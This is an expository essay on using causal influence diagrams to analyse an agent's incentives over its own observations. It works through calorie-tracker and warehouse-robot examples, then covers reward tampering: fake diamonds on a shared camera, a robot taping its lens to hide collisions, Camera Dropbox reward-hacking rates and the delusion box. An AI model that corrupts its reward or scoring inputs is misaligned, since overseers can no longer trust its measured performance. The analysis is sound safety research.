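# Causal influence diagrams and an agent's incentives to control its own observations and beliefs

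## What an influence diagram shows, and the two behaviours to be told apart

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the decision, the goal and whatever else bears on them, and its arrows show what affects what and what the decision-maker knows when it chooses. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1980s to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead assume an agent that already chooses well, and use the graph to work out what it could gain by knowing or influencing each part of its surroundings. This analysis doesn't require knowledge of the agent's inner workings, only the assumption, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) put it in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, that the agent is smart enough to do what serves its goals. The awkward cases are those in which the agent can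 influence its own source of information.

Suppose two delivery robots in separate warehouses each put tape over their front camera. The first shares its aisles with a rival firm's robot. The rival's operators have noticed that a robot brakes when it sees theirs coming, so theirs drives straight through every crossing while the first robot waits. Once the first robot's lens is visibly taped, it can't see the rival to brake for it, so the rival slows down instead and the first robot delivers more parcels. The second robot has no rival. Its score is the number of parcels it delivers minus the number of its collisions, which the scoring software counts using the robot's own camera. With the lens taped, the camera records no collisions, so the robot's score goes up even though it hits more shelves than before.

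An onlooker sees the same act in both warehouses. Watching for longer may not help much. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written for mathematicians, Levine (2026) notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, so nobody can recover both from behaviour without further assumptions. A diagram is a way to write down such assumptions. The question here is whether we can then use a graph of the decision problem to tell the two robots apart, and answering it requires some formal concepts.

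### Nodes, arrows and policies

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example with four nodes. A machine-learning system recommends a daily calorie intake to a user, and its objective is the user's fitness. The right intake depends on how physically active the user is. The system cannot measure this, but it has a step count from a fitness tracker.

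The recommendation is the decision node, which the agent chooses. Fitness is the utility node, which the agent tries to maximise. Physical activity and the step count are chance nodes, which the agent does not choose. The arrows from activity to the step count, from activity to fitness and from the recommendation to fitness represent causal influence. The fourth arrow runs from the step count to the recommendation. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its descendants are the nodes that can be reached from it by following arrows forward. The graph cannot contain loops, so an agent can never observe a consequence of a decision before making it.

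An arrow from a variable into the utility node means that the variable contributes to value directly. A variable without such an arrow may still matter instrumentally, through what it causes. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) builds this distinction into its procedure for constructing influence diagrams. The step count has no arrow into fitness because a higher reading does not itself make anyone fitter. The reading is useful to the system only because it provides information about activity.

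If an influence diagram has no directed path from one node to another, the first cannot affect the second, whatever the parameter values. A path means only that an effect is possible, since some parameter values may cancel it or make it zero. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) concludes that, for agents that might interfere with their own rewards, a diagram alone can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish one.

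Working out the system's choice from the graph requires numbers. Suppose that half of all users are active, that the tracker classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly as "high" or "low", and that fitness is 1 if the recommended intake suits the user's activity and 0 if it does not. A policy is a rule that gives the decision, or the probability of each decision, for everything the agent might observe. The system has four deterministic policies: follow the step count, do the opposite, always recommend the high intake, or always recommend the low one. The expected utility of a policy is the average value of the utility node when the agent uses that policy. For these four policies it is 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 respectively. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility, so the system follows the step count.

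The two robots need slightly more than this. Taping a lens and then driving are two decisions, where the calorie system has one, and the driving depends on what the lens lets through. The analysis in *Agent Incentives* covers single decisions, but a longer problem can often be reduced to that form by fixing the rule for the later decisions in advance and treating them as chance nodes. The rival also makes decisions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with extending the diagrams to several agents, each with its own decision and utility nodes. If the rival reacts to the robot's general habit of braking, rather than to any one manoeuvre, the graph also needs nodes for the rules that the agents follow, which makes it a mechanised graph.

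### When one variable carries news of another

The step count is useful because it gives information about activity, and information can travel along arrows in either direction. The rule for when it does is called d-separation. To apply it, we trace any path between two nodes, ignoring which way its arrows point, and look at each set of three consecutive nodes along it. The arrows connecting those three nodes can form three patterns.

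In a chain, X → W → Y, X and Y can carry information about each other until someone observes the middle node, W. In the standard example, which Everitt and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a burglar sets off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a call from the security company. The call is evidence of a burglar, but it adds no evidence for a householder who already knows that the alarm rang.

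A fork, X ← W → Y, behaves in the same way. Activity affects both the step count and, for a given recommendation, fitness. Among people on the same diet, the tracker's step count therefore predicts fitness, but it gives no further information about fitness once we know how active each person is.

In a collider, X → W ← Y, by contrast, learning about X changes the probability of Y only after someone observes W or one of its descendants. Suppose a burglary and a small earthquake each have a probability of 10 per cent, independently, and the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them happens. Before anyone knows whether the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake doesn't change the probability of a burglary. Once the alarm is known to have rung, that probability is 0.10/0.19, about 53 per cent, and news of an earthquake brings it back down to 10 per cent, because the earthquake already explains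 the alarm. A camera picture is also a collider, since it depends on both the aisle in front and the state of the lens. If the picture is dark, the cause could be a dark aisle or a strip of tape on the lens, and evidence for one makes the other less likely.

A path is active when every three-node stretch along it lets information through. Given a set of observed nodes, two nodes are d-separated when no path between them is active, and d-connected otherwise. D-separated variables are independent whatever numbers are attached to the graph, but d-connected variables are guaranteed to be dependent only for some set of numbers. The graphical tests for an agent's incentives (value of information, value of control, response incentive and instrumental control incentive) have the same form, in that a graph "admits" an incentive when some set of numbers on it would produce one.

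### Functions, noise and interventions

Two of those tests depend on what would have happened if a variable had taken another value. Probabilities alone do not determine this, but a structural causal influence model does. It consists of the graph, a noise variable for each node, a probability distribution under which the noise variables are independent of one another, and, for every node except the decision, a function that computes the node's value from its parents and its noise. All the randomness in the model comes from the noise variables. In the calorie example, one noise variable determines whether the user is active, and another determines whether the tracker errs, which happens with probability 0.2. The step count matches the user's true activity unless the tracker errs, in which case it indicates the opposite. The agent supplies the function for the decision, which is called its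 policy.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Levine gives the example of a smoke machine. Seeing smoke in the air raises the probability that there is a fire, but producing smoke with a machine does not.

Suppose someone shakes every tracker until it reads "high", an intervention written do(step count = high). Of these users, 50 per cent are active, compared with 80 per cent of users whose trackers read "high" unaided. A system that still follows the step count recommends the high intake to all of them, and its expected utility falls from 0.8 to 0.5. We can also follow a single user through the change by holding the noise fixed. An inactive user whose tracker had worked properly would have received the low intake and had a fitness of 1, but now receives the high intake and has a fitness of 0. The value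 a variable takes under an intervention is called its potential response. A soft intervention replaces the function that determines a variable with another function of the same parents. We need soft interventions to ask what an agent would gain by choosing how a variable is determined.

The last construction is the nested potential response. Carey and colleagues explain it with a lecturer who can put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and through attendance. Write L for whether the lecture is online, A for attendance and T for test results. If l means that the lecture is online, then $T_{A_l}$ is the test result that would follow if L kept its actual value, say offline, but attendance took the value it would have had under do(L = l). This isolates the part of an effect that passes through one chosen variable. Tape on a lens also affects a robot's score by more than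 one route, since it changes both what the scoring software receives and what the robot can see while driving.

### Real payoff and estimated utility

The discussion so far treats utility as a single quantity, but the second robot's case involves two. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which tracks the task the designers care about, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. The same distinction applies, in somewhat broader terms, to agents that are not reinforcement learners. The real payoff is the quantity the goal is about, regardless of what the agent observes or believes about it. The estimated utility is the value computed from the agent's observations, beliefs or reward signal.

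The real payoff in both warehouses is parcels delivered per hour minus collisions. The first robot delivers 6 parcels with a clear lens and 9 with a taped one, has no collisions in either case, and is scored by accurate ceiling cameras. With a clear lens, the second robot delivers 10 parcels and has 3 collisions. With a taped lens, it delivers 8 and has 5 collisions, none of which are reported to the scoring software.

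| | Real payoff, clear lens | Real payoff, taped lens | Estimated utility, clear lens | Estimated utility, taped lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Second robot | 7 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

The first robot shows strategic ignorance, in which an agent avoids or degrades its information because the real payoff (R) is higher without that information. The second shows belief corruption, in which an agent changes its observations, or the way it forms beliefs, so that estimated utility (E) rises but R does not. Strategic ignorance requires the expected value of R to be higher with the tape than without it. Belief corruption requires the expected value of E to be higher with the tape and the expected value of R to be no higher. E rises in both rows of the table, so a rise in E does not distinguish the two behaviours.

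Belief corruption can occur even when the agent knows the truth. The second robot might register every jolt through its wheels and know what it has hit, and its score would still rise. Strategic ignorance requires something outside the agent that responds to whether the agent is informed. The calorie system can always ignore its step count, so having one cannot lower the best fitness it can expect to achieve. The first robot could also ignore its camera, but a rival that sees a clear lens expects it to brake and drives accordingly.

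### What the utility node stands for

An optimal policy maximises the expected value of the utility node, and the modeller has to choose whether that node represents the real payoff or the estimate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why this choice matters with an example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's report. The station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on. If the developers check the system's answers against a different station, its utility depends on the actual weather. An optimal system that learns of the fault then stops repeating the report and answers from the other measurements, or from how windy the place usually is. If utility depends only on matching the figure in the report, the optimal answer is still "no wind", even when the wind is strong.

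Developers cannot always choose the better of these because, as Friedl and colleagues point out, a training objective cannot depend directly on something the developers do not observe. A faithful diagram of a training set-up will therefore often have an estimate in its utility node. Levine warns that the trained system often does not adopt the training objective as its own goal, especially when conditions after training differ from those during it. A modeller who draws a utility node for such a system is claiming something about what it pursues, and may be wrong.

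The rest of the graph may likewise describe either the world as it is or the world as the agent takes it to be. Friedl and colleagues use a separate diagram for each. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that in practice a learning agent works from the assumptions a diagram encodes, without access to the full causal model behind it. An agent that does not know its score comes from its own camera has no reason to tape over the lens, even if the true graph shows an incentive to do so.

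Everitt and colleagues concede a version of the point for tampering with a reward function. They write that one cannot tell from an ordinary model of states, actions and rewards whether tampering has occurred. Somebody has to interpret part of the environment as the reward function and state when it is supposed to match the intended one. The second robot's warehouse needs the same kind of interpretation. If the utility node holds the score, a path runs from the tape through the picture and the recorded collisions to utility, and taping is optimal, scoring 8 against 7 for not taping. If the node holds the real payoff instead, the picture can affect utility only through the robot's own driving, and the robot loses 4 points an hour by taping.

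## A fitness tracker: four graphical tests applied to an observation

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues extend the calorie example with two nodes. One is the tracker's firmware, which affects the step count. The other is an estimate of the distance walked, which depends only on the step count and some noise of its own. The system observes the step count and the estimated distance, but not the firmware or the user's activity. As before, half of all users are active and the tracker is right 80 per cent of the time.

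We can apply four tests to any node in this graph. A node has value of information if the system would do better if it could see the node, and value of control if the system would do better if it could rewrite the rule that determines the node. There is a response incentive on the node if the system's best advice would change when the node changed, and an instrumental control incentive if the system's decision can affect fitness through the node. Each test has a definition, which depends on the numbers in the model, and a graphical criterion, which depends only on the arrows.

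### Value of information

Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966. To find it for a node X, we solve the decision problem with and without an information link from X to the decision, and subtract the results. The system earns 0.8 with the step count and 0.5 without it, so the count is worth 0.3. If the system could see activity directly, its advice would always suit the user and it would earn 1. Activity is worth 0.2 to a system that already has the step count and 0.5 to one without it. The definition covers only nodes that the decision does not affect, since a link from an affected node back to the decision would create a loop, which the graph cannot contain.

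Under the graphical criterion, a graph admits value of information for X if and only if X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. An observation that meets this condition is called requisite. The step count is requisite because the path step count ← activity → fitness is active as long as activity is unobserved. The estimated distance is not requisite because every path from it to fitness that avoids the decision passes through the step count, which the system already has, so the estimate cannot add any information about activity.

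Firmware is a less obvious case because it is unconnected to activity until the system observes the step count, which is a collider between the two. Suppose half of all trackers have firmware that swaps "high" and "low", and trackers make no other errors. A system that sees only the count learns nothing about activity and earns 0.5, as does a system that knows only the firmware. A system that knows both earns 1.

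The proof that the criterion is complete, meaning that every node which passes it has value of information for some set of numbers, uses the same pattern. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give the hidden variables random signs, +1 or −1, and make the payoff the product of the decision and one hidden sign. Each collider shows the product of its two neighbours, so the agent learns from it only whether their signs agree. Observing X gives the agent one sign, from which it can work out all the others, and this raises its expected payoff from 0 to 1.

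Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon in 1998, Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson in 2001, and Ross Shachter had already proved the other half, that a node that fails the criterion is never worth observing. Everitt and colleagues describe their completeness proof as the first correct one, and note that two other groups found the result independently after their preprint appeared. In an earlier attempt, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen had wrongly assumed that if utility depends on X, then X must be worth knowing. For problems with several decisions, *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives the first complete criterion.

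Suppose that 90 per cent of users are active and the tracker is the same as before. A "low" reading now cuts the probability that a user is active from 90 per cent to about 69, so the high intake is still the better advice. The step count has no value to the system, because its expected utility is 0.9 with or without it. The graph is unchanged and still *admits* value of information for the step count, but the model with these numbers does not *have* it.

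In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues point to a theorem by Christopher Meek, which shows that d-connected variables are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and suggest that it could probably be adapted to incentives. An incentive that the graph allows would then almost always be present. For value of information, that looks too hopeful. The count is worthless whenever more than 80 per cent or fewer than 20 per cent of users are active, and small changes to the numbers within those ranges do not restore its value. Such exceptions occur whenever the evidence is too weak to change the best decision, so they are not limited to rare cases in which effects happen to cancel.

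### Free information and the agent that may ignore it

In all of these examples the value of information is zero or more. For a single agent that chooses optimally, this is a theorem, and the diagram makes the proof short. Write $\Pi^-$ for the policies that do not use X and $\Pi^+$ for those that may. When we add an information link from X, every chance node and utility node keeps its function, since the link leads only into the decision, and the agent supplies the decision's function itself. A policy that ignores X therefore earns exactly what it earned before. It also still belongs to the set of available policies, so $\Pi^-$ is contained in $\Pi^+$, and

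$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi^+} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi^-} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U].$$

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version in 1967. He compared an agent that picks the best act after seeing the evidence e with one that must pick a single act for all evidence:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, e] \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, e].$$

In the tracker example, the two readings are equally likely and the best advice yields 0.8 after either one, so the left side is 0.8. The high intake yields 0.8 after "high" and 0.2 after "low", an average of 0.5, and the low intake does no better, so the right side is 0.5. The left side is strictly larger whenever the evidence might change which act is best.

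Before Good, Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that he left unpublished, had proved that free information is beneficial in expectation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies another forerunner, a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of the tracker in bad light that makes "high" more likely but not certain.

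The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof assumes. In the diagram, observing X must not itself lower the agent's utility. Everything outside the decision must keep the function it had, so no other agent may behave differently because this one is informed. The rival in the first robot's warehouse violates this condition. The agent must also be able to disregard what it has seen, and it must maximise expected utility with definite probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose.

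So far we have compared having an observation with lacking it. An agent may also degrade an observation without losing it, so we need a definition of "less informative". The statistician David Blackwell introduced the standard one in the early 1950s. A signal is a garbling of another if we could produce it by adding noise to the other, where the noise does not depend on the state of the world. Suppose a faulty display flips a quarter of the tracker's readings at random. The displayed reading is then right 65 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). It is a garbling of the original reading, and so is the estimated walking distance.

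Blackwell's theorem links this definition to decisions. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out three equivalent conditions: one signal is a garbling of another, every strategy available with the garbled signal is also available with the original, and every Bayesian decision-maker likes the original at least as much in every decision problem. It is easy to prove that garbling never helps. An agent with the clear reading could flip a quarter of its readings itself and then do whatever it would have done with the faulty display, so it can't be worse off with the clear one. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if one signal is not a garbling of another, an agent does better with the first in some decision problem. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this with a separating-hyperplane argument.

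Some pairs of signals cannot be ranked. Suppose one tracker reads "high" for all active users and 40 per cent of inactive ones, while another reads "low" for all inactive users and 40 per cent of active ones. The system earns 0.8 in the calorie problem with either tracker, and neither tracker is a garbling of the other. If a high intake were dangerous for inactive people, the system would do better with the second tracker, because its "high" readings are always correct. An agent that swaps one of these trackers for the other may gain, but the gain comes from having a different kind of evidence, not from ignorance.

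The value-of-information test can therefore never show a gain from ignorance, because its lowest possible result is zero. A zero means that the agent has no use for the observation, but does not show whether the agent would be better off without it. For the first robot, a test that adds or removes the link from the camera while keeping the rival's behaviour fixed gives the camera a positive or zero value, even though the robot gains 3 parcels an hour by blinding it.

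### Response incentives and the minimal reduction

An observation can influence a decision as well as inform it. Everitt and colleagues capture this influence with the response incentive. A policy responds to X if some intervention do(X = x) changes the decision under some setting of the noise. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. If an inactive user with a working tracker had instead been active, the tracker would have read "high" and the system would have switched its advice. The system therefore responds to activity, which it never observes.

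A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. The minimal reduction, which the paper credits to Lauritzen and Nilsson, is the graph left after deleting every information link that comes from a nonrequisite observation. In the tracker example, this removes only the link from estimated distance to calorie advice. Activity, firmware and the step count still have directed paths to calorie advice, so the graph admits a response incentive on each of them, but not on estimated distance.

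Deleting the link is safe because some optimal policy doesn't use it. We can construct one from any optimal policy that uses both the count and the distance by always giving it the same made-up distance instead of the real one. Given the count, the distance provides no further information about fitness, so the advice that was best for the made-up distance is also best for the real one, and the altered policy has the same expected utility. Since this policy doesn't respond to the distance, there is no response incentive. The definition has to require a response from *every* optimal policy because another one might still use the distance to break ties. Conversely, if a path from X to the decision remains, the construction with random signs can be adapted so that any policy that doesn't respond to X loses utility.

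Value of information and response incentives usually go together, but not always. Carey and colleagues mention a pilot whose altitude sensors have broken beyond repair. The pilot would benefit from knowing the altitude, but that information can't reach the controls, so the altitude has value of information and no response incentive. The reverse is true of race in a model that predicts university grades from an applicant's high school, where race affects which school the applicant attended. Knowing the applicant's race adds nothing once the model has the school, but every optimal predictor may still respond to race through the school. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive.

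### Value of control, for information or directly

The next test imagines more power than the agent has. Everitt and colleagues quote Shachter and David Heckerman, who describe the value of control as what a decision-maker should be willing to pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable optimally. Formally, the agent chooses a soft intervention $g^X$ on X together with its policy. X has positive value of control if

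$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{g^X}].$$

The right side can't be lower than the left, since the wizard may leave the old rule in place.

If the system could choose how the step count depends on activity, it could make the two match every time, which would raise its expected utility from 0.8 to 1. A count that was *always wrong* would be just as useful, because the system could give the opposite advice. Forcing the count to read "high" for everyone would lower expected utility to 0.5, as shaking the trackers did, so someone who considered only fixed values would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its own observation.

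A graph admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to utility. Shachter showed in 1986 that X must be an ancestor of a utility node. The minimal reduction makes this condition stricter by excluding effects that reach utility only through an observation the agent can ignore, since these have no value. The estimated distance has a path to fitness in the original graph but not in the reduction. Even a better estimate would add no information, because it would be computed from a count the system already has.

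The paths also show why the agent would benefit from controlling a node X. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of incentive, and this is its most important distinction for observations. The agent has an incentive for direct control if a directed path runs from X to utility without passing through the decision. It has an incentive for information if a directed path from X to utility does pass through the decision, and another path between them, one that does not follow the arrows all the way, is active given the decision and the agent's observations. For the step count and the firmware, the agent has only an incentive for information, because their only directed paths to fitness go through the advice and they are also connected to fitness by way of activity. For activity, the incentive is for direct control, because an arrow runs straight from activity to fitness.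 The agent can have both kinds of incentive for the same node, and it has at least one for any node with positive value of control.

The labels describe routes through the graph, however, and don't always show why the agent benefits from using them. In the worked example, activity affects fitness only by determining which advice is right. A wizard could still raise the system's expected utility to 1 by making every user active, because the system would then know what to recommend without an observation. This is classed as direct control, although the system benefits because its users become predictable. Carey and colleagues cite Stuart Russell for a similar worry that a social media algorithm that picks content to win clicks may change people in ways that make them easier to predict.

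A variable can also have value of information without value of control, or the reverse. Dirty gym clothes are worth observing because they are evidence of activity that the step count may have missed. Controlling them has no value, since dirtying someone's clothes by other means does not make that person fitter. The opposite is true of the tracker's designer. If the system already knows the firmware, it learns nothing more from information about the designer, but a more skilful designer would have produced a better tracker.

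If an observation affects utility only through the agent's own decision, the agent cannot raise its best attainable expected utility by adding independent noise to that observation. This follows from Blackwell's theorem, because the noisy observation is a garbling of the original. So if a single optimal agent does gain by adding noise to an observation, some of the gain must reach utility by a path that does not pass through its decision.

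### An earlier decision, and the instrumental control incentive

A chess program would benefit from control over whether its opponent resigns at once. It usually has no means of bringing that about, and Carey and colleagues count this as a shortcoming of the older analysis, which included control that the agent could never have. The instrumental control incentive keeps to effects the agent can actually produce. It uses the nested potential response $U_{X_d}$, the utility that would follow if only X felt a change of the decision to d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

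$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D],$$

where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ stands for what the agent has observed. In words, if the agent could choose its effect on X separately from all its other effects, would the choice make a difference?

The criterion is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, then $X_d$ equals X. If no path leads from X to utility, changing X does not affect utility. In either case, the two expectations are equal. When there is such a path, we can make every node along it copy the one before, so that the choice of d affects utility through X.

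In the calorie example, the step count fails this test because the system reads the count before giving its advice, and the advice can't change it. Suppose instead that the system first decides whether to upgrade the firmware, and that the new version is right 95 per cent of the time. We turn the later decision into a chance node by fixing its rule: the advice follows the step count, which is the best policy with either version. A path now runs from the upgrade through firmware, step count and advice to fitness. Upgrading is optimal and gives an expected utility of 0.95. If the step count alone behaved as though the system had kept the old firmware, expected utility would be 0.8. Because these values differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive on its own observation.

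The table shows which incentives the graph admits for each node. The calorie advice is the only decision in every column except the last, which adds the upgrade.

| Node | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive, advice only | Instrumental control incentive, upgrade added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
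| Firmware | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Step count | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Estimated distance | no | no | no | no | no |

The upgrade will change the estimated distance too, even though the system has no incentive to change it. For this reason, Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Turning the later advice into a chance node also hides the fact that the path runs through a choice by the same agent. The modeller therefore has to keep track of which chance nodes used to be decisions in order to tell an incentive for information from one for direct control.

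The definition requires only that two expected utilities be "not equal", so the presence of an incentive doesn't reveal which way the agent will change the observation, if at all. Suppose the upgrade carries a fee that takes 0.3 off the payoff. Upgrading now earns 0.65, so the system keeps its old firmware and earns 0.8. Expected utility would be 0.95 if the step count alone could behave as though the upgrade had gone ahead, so there is still an instrumental control incentive on the count, even though the optimal policy leaves the count as it is. Or suppose the only alternative to the present firmware is a version that produces random readings. The system again keeps what it has, and the expected utilities again differ, 0.5 against 0.8. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that criteria of this kind also cannot compare the strength of different incentives. The graph by itself shows even less,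 because a path establishes only that some set of numbers would produce an incentive.

Suppose an insurer also pays the system a bonus of 1 for every "high" reading, and the alternative firmware reads "high" for everyone. With honest firmware, the system expects 0.8 from its advice and 0.5 from the bonus, for a total of 1.3. With rigged firmware, the advice suits only half of the users, so the system expects 0.5 from its advice and 1 from the bonus, for a total of 1.5. The optimal system therefore chooses the rigged firmware, which destroys the information in its own observation. The instrumental control test still gives "yes" for the step count, as it did when the system made the count more accurate for free. The graph differs only by a direct arrow from the step count to utility.

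## A camera that supplies both the agent and its reward function

The insurer's bonus added a direct arrow from an observation to utility. Reinforcement-learning agents, which act to maximise their total reward, often have such an arrow from the start, because a program called the reward function computes their rewards from observations. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues study this arrow in a small gridworld where the agent and the reward function share one camera.

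### Fake diamonds on the lens

The agent walks around a grid and can push a diamond or a rock by walking into it. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function receives the same picture. At each step the reward depends on the number of diamonds in the latest picture of the goal area.

Two tiles of the grid alter the camera. When the agent visits the first, a fake diamond is added to the camera's image of one visible tile. Visiting the second adds a fake rock instead. Each fake stays in the same part of the camera's view, so it moves with the agent. The camera can hold four fakes, and trying to add a fifth clears them all.

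The model has a state $S_t$, which includes the positions of the diamonds and rocks at time t, and an observation parameter $\Theta^O_t$, which determines how the camera turns the state into a picture. Here the parameter records which tiles carry a fake. The picture $O_t$ and the reward $R_t$ follow from them:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t), \qquad R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t, A_t).$$

The agent's action $A_t$ may depend on the current picture and on all earlier pictures and actions. It affects the next state and the next observation parameter.

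Some changes to the parameter are harmless. If the agent turns its head, the picture shows different tiles, as the designers expect. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function's input as changing the relationship between the picture and the task-relevant features of the state beyond the range the designers intended. The definition has to mention task-relevant features because a camera with a photograph held in front of it still accurately shows what is in front of it. We can check the relationship by intervening. With a clear lens, placing a diamond in view in an empty goal area raises the count in the picture from 0 to 1. With four fake diamonds on the lens, the count is 4 whether or not we place the real one.

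The paper's grid contains one diamond. An honest agent delivers it in two moves and then stops. To compare this with tampering, suppose that the agent earns a reward of 1 per step for each diamond in the picture of the goal area, and that collecting four fakes and walking to the goal area takes 12 moves.

| Policy | Diamonds delivered | Observed reward over 15 steps | Observed reward over 20 steps |
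|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond and stop | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Collect four fakes, then face the goal area | 0 | 12 | 32 |

The real payoff is the number of diamonds delivered, and the estimated utility is the observed reward. Over 20 steps, tampering raises the estimate from 18 to 32 but lowers the real payoff from 1 to 0, so it is belief corruption. Once all four tiles show diamonds, a real diamond adds nothing to the count, and the agent will deliver one only if it lies on the way. Over 15 steps, the graph is the same but the honest policy earns more observed reward. Claim 6 of the paper is therefore that a standard reinforcement-learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with the input to its reward function.

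Tampering can be optimal even when it gains the agent very little. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) computes optimal policies for gridworlds with a bounded reward and an extra action that tampers with it. In one setting, the optimal policy tampered once and still reached the goal, gaining only 0.012 over the best route without tampering. A penalty of just over 0.0114 per use was enough to stop the tampering. These figures come from a version in which the agent sees everything, so tampering did not reduce its information.

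### Two routes through one picture

Everitt and colleagues trace the tampering incentive along the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

The first action changes the lens, which changes the picture and therefore the reward. The picture also affects the next reward through a longer path, $O_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to O_3 \to R_3$, because the agent uses it to choose its next action. A fake diamond therefore raises the reward through the first path but may lower the next reward through the second by hiding what the agent needs to see. The paper concludes that a shared camera "somewhat" curtails the incentive to tamper.

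How much the shared camera discourages tampering depends on how much the agent needs to see. Suppose the goal area is in a different place in each episode. An agent with a clear lens always finds it and earns 1 per step for the real diamond. An agent with four fakes finds it with probability q, earning 4 per step if it does and nothing otherwise. Ignoring the time spent walking, four fakes earn 4q per step on average, so tampering earns more than the real diamond whenever q is above one quarter. The agent could also stop at three fakes and look through the remaining tile. If it then finds the goal area 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when all four tiles are covered, three fakes earn 2.7 on average and four earn 2. In this case the shared camera reduces the number of fakes from four to three, but doesn't prevent tampering.

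The check also protects only the information that the agent needs to collect *observed* reward. An agent that has memorized the way to the goal area can give up its view of the diamonds without losing any of that reward.

Suppose that the agent and the reward function have separate cameras. The agent can tape the reward function's lens and keep its own clear, so it loses nothing along the second path. The second warehouse robot, which shares its camera with the scoring software, gains only 1 point by taping the lens, because it then delivers fewer parcels. If the software had its own camera and the robot taped that one instead, the robot would still deliver 10 parcels and none of its 3 collisions would count. Its score would rise from 7 to 10, a gain three times as large. The real payoff would at first stay at 7 instead of falling to 3, because the robot could still see where it was going.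 But it might soon fall, because a robot whose collisions no longer count has no reason to avoid shelves unless hitting them slows it down.

Researchers have trained agents in Camera Dropbox, a gridworld of this second kind from *MONA* (2025). The agent pushes boxes into a hole with a camera pointed at it, and the designers want only one box in the hole. The observed reward is 1 for every box, while the ideal reward, which the agent never receives, is 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes, for an observed total of 2 and an ideal total of 0, before a small penalty for each step. The agent does not see through the camera, so it loses no information by blocking it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's released data that ordinary reinforcement learning ended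 with reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent.

MONA's remedy is to optimise each action only over a short horizon and reward it with the approval of an overseer who looks further ahead. Blocking the camera then no longer leads to anything the agent is optimising for. The rate of hacking fell to zero in this experiment, but the approval came from a policy already computed to be optimal for the ideal reward. When Heath used a learned overseer instead, in much shorter training runs, the best run also had no hacking but produced the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time.

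### The delusion box

The idea that an agent might need the information it has an incentive to falsify goes back to 2011, when Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent. The world produces a raw observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$, where $d$ is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first $d$ leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, each able to learn about any computable environment, would use the box. They present their answers as "statements" with supporting arguments, and do not claim that all of them are as rigorous as theorems.

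The reinforcement learner uses the box. Its reward is part of its observation, so it programs the box to replace that part with 1, the maximum. It does this once it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box existing, if not sooner, where $\bar r$ is the reward it expects without the box. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

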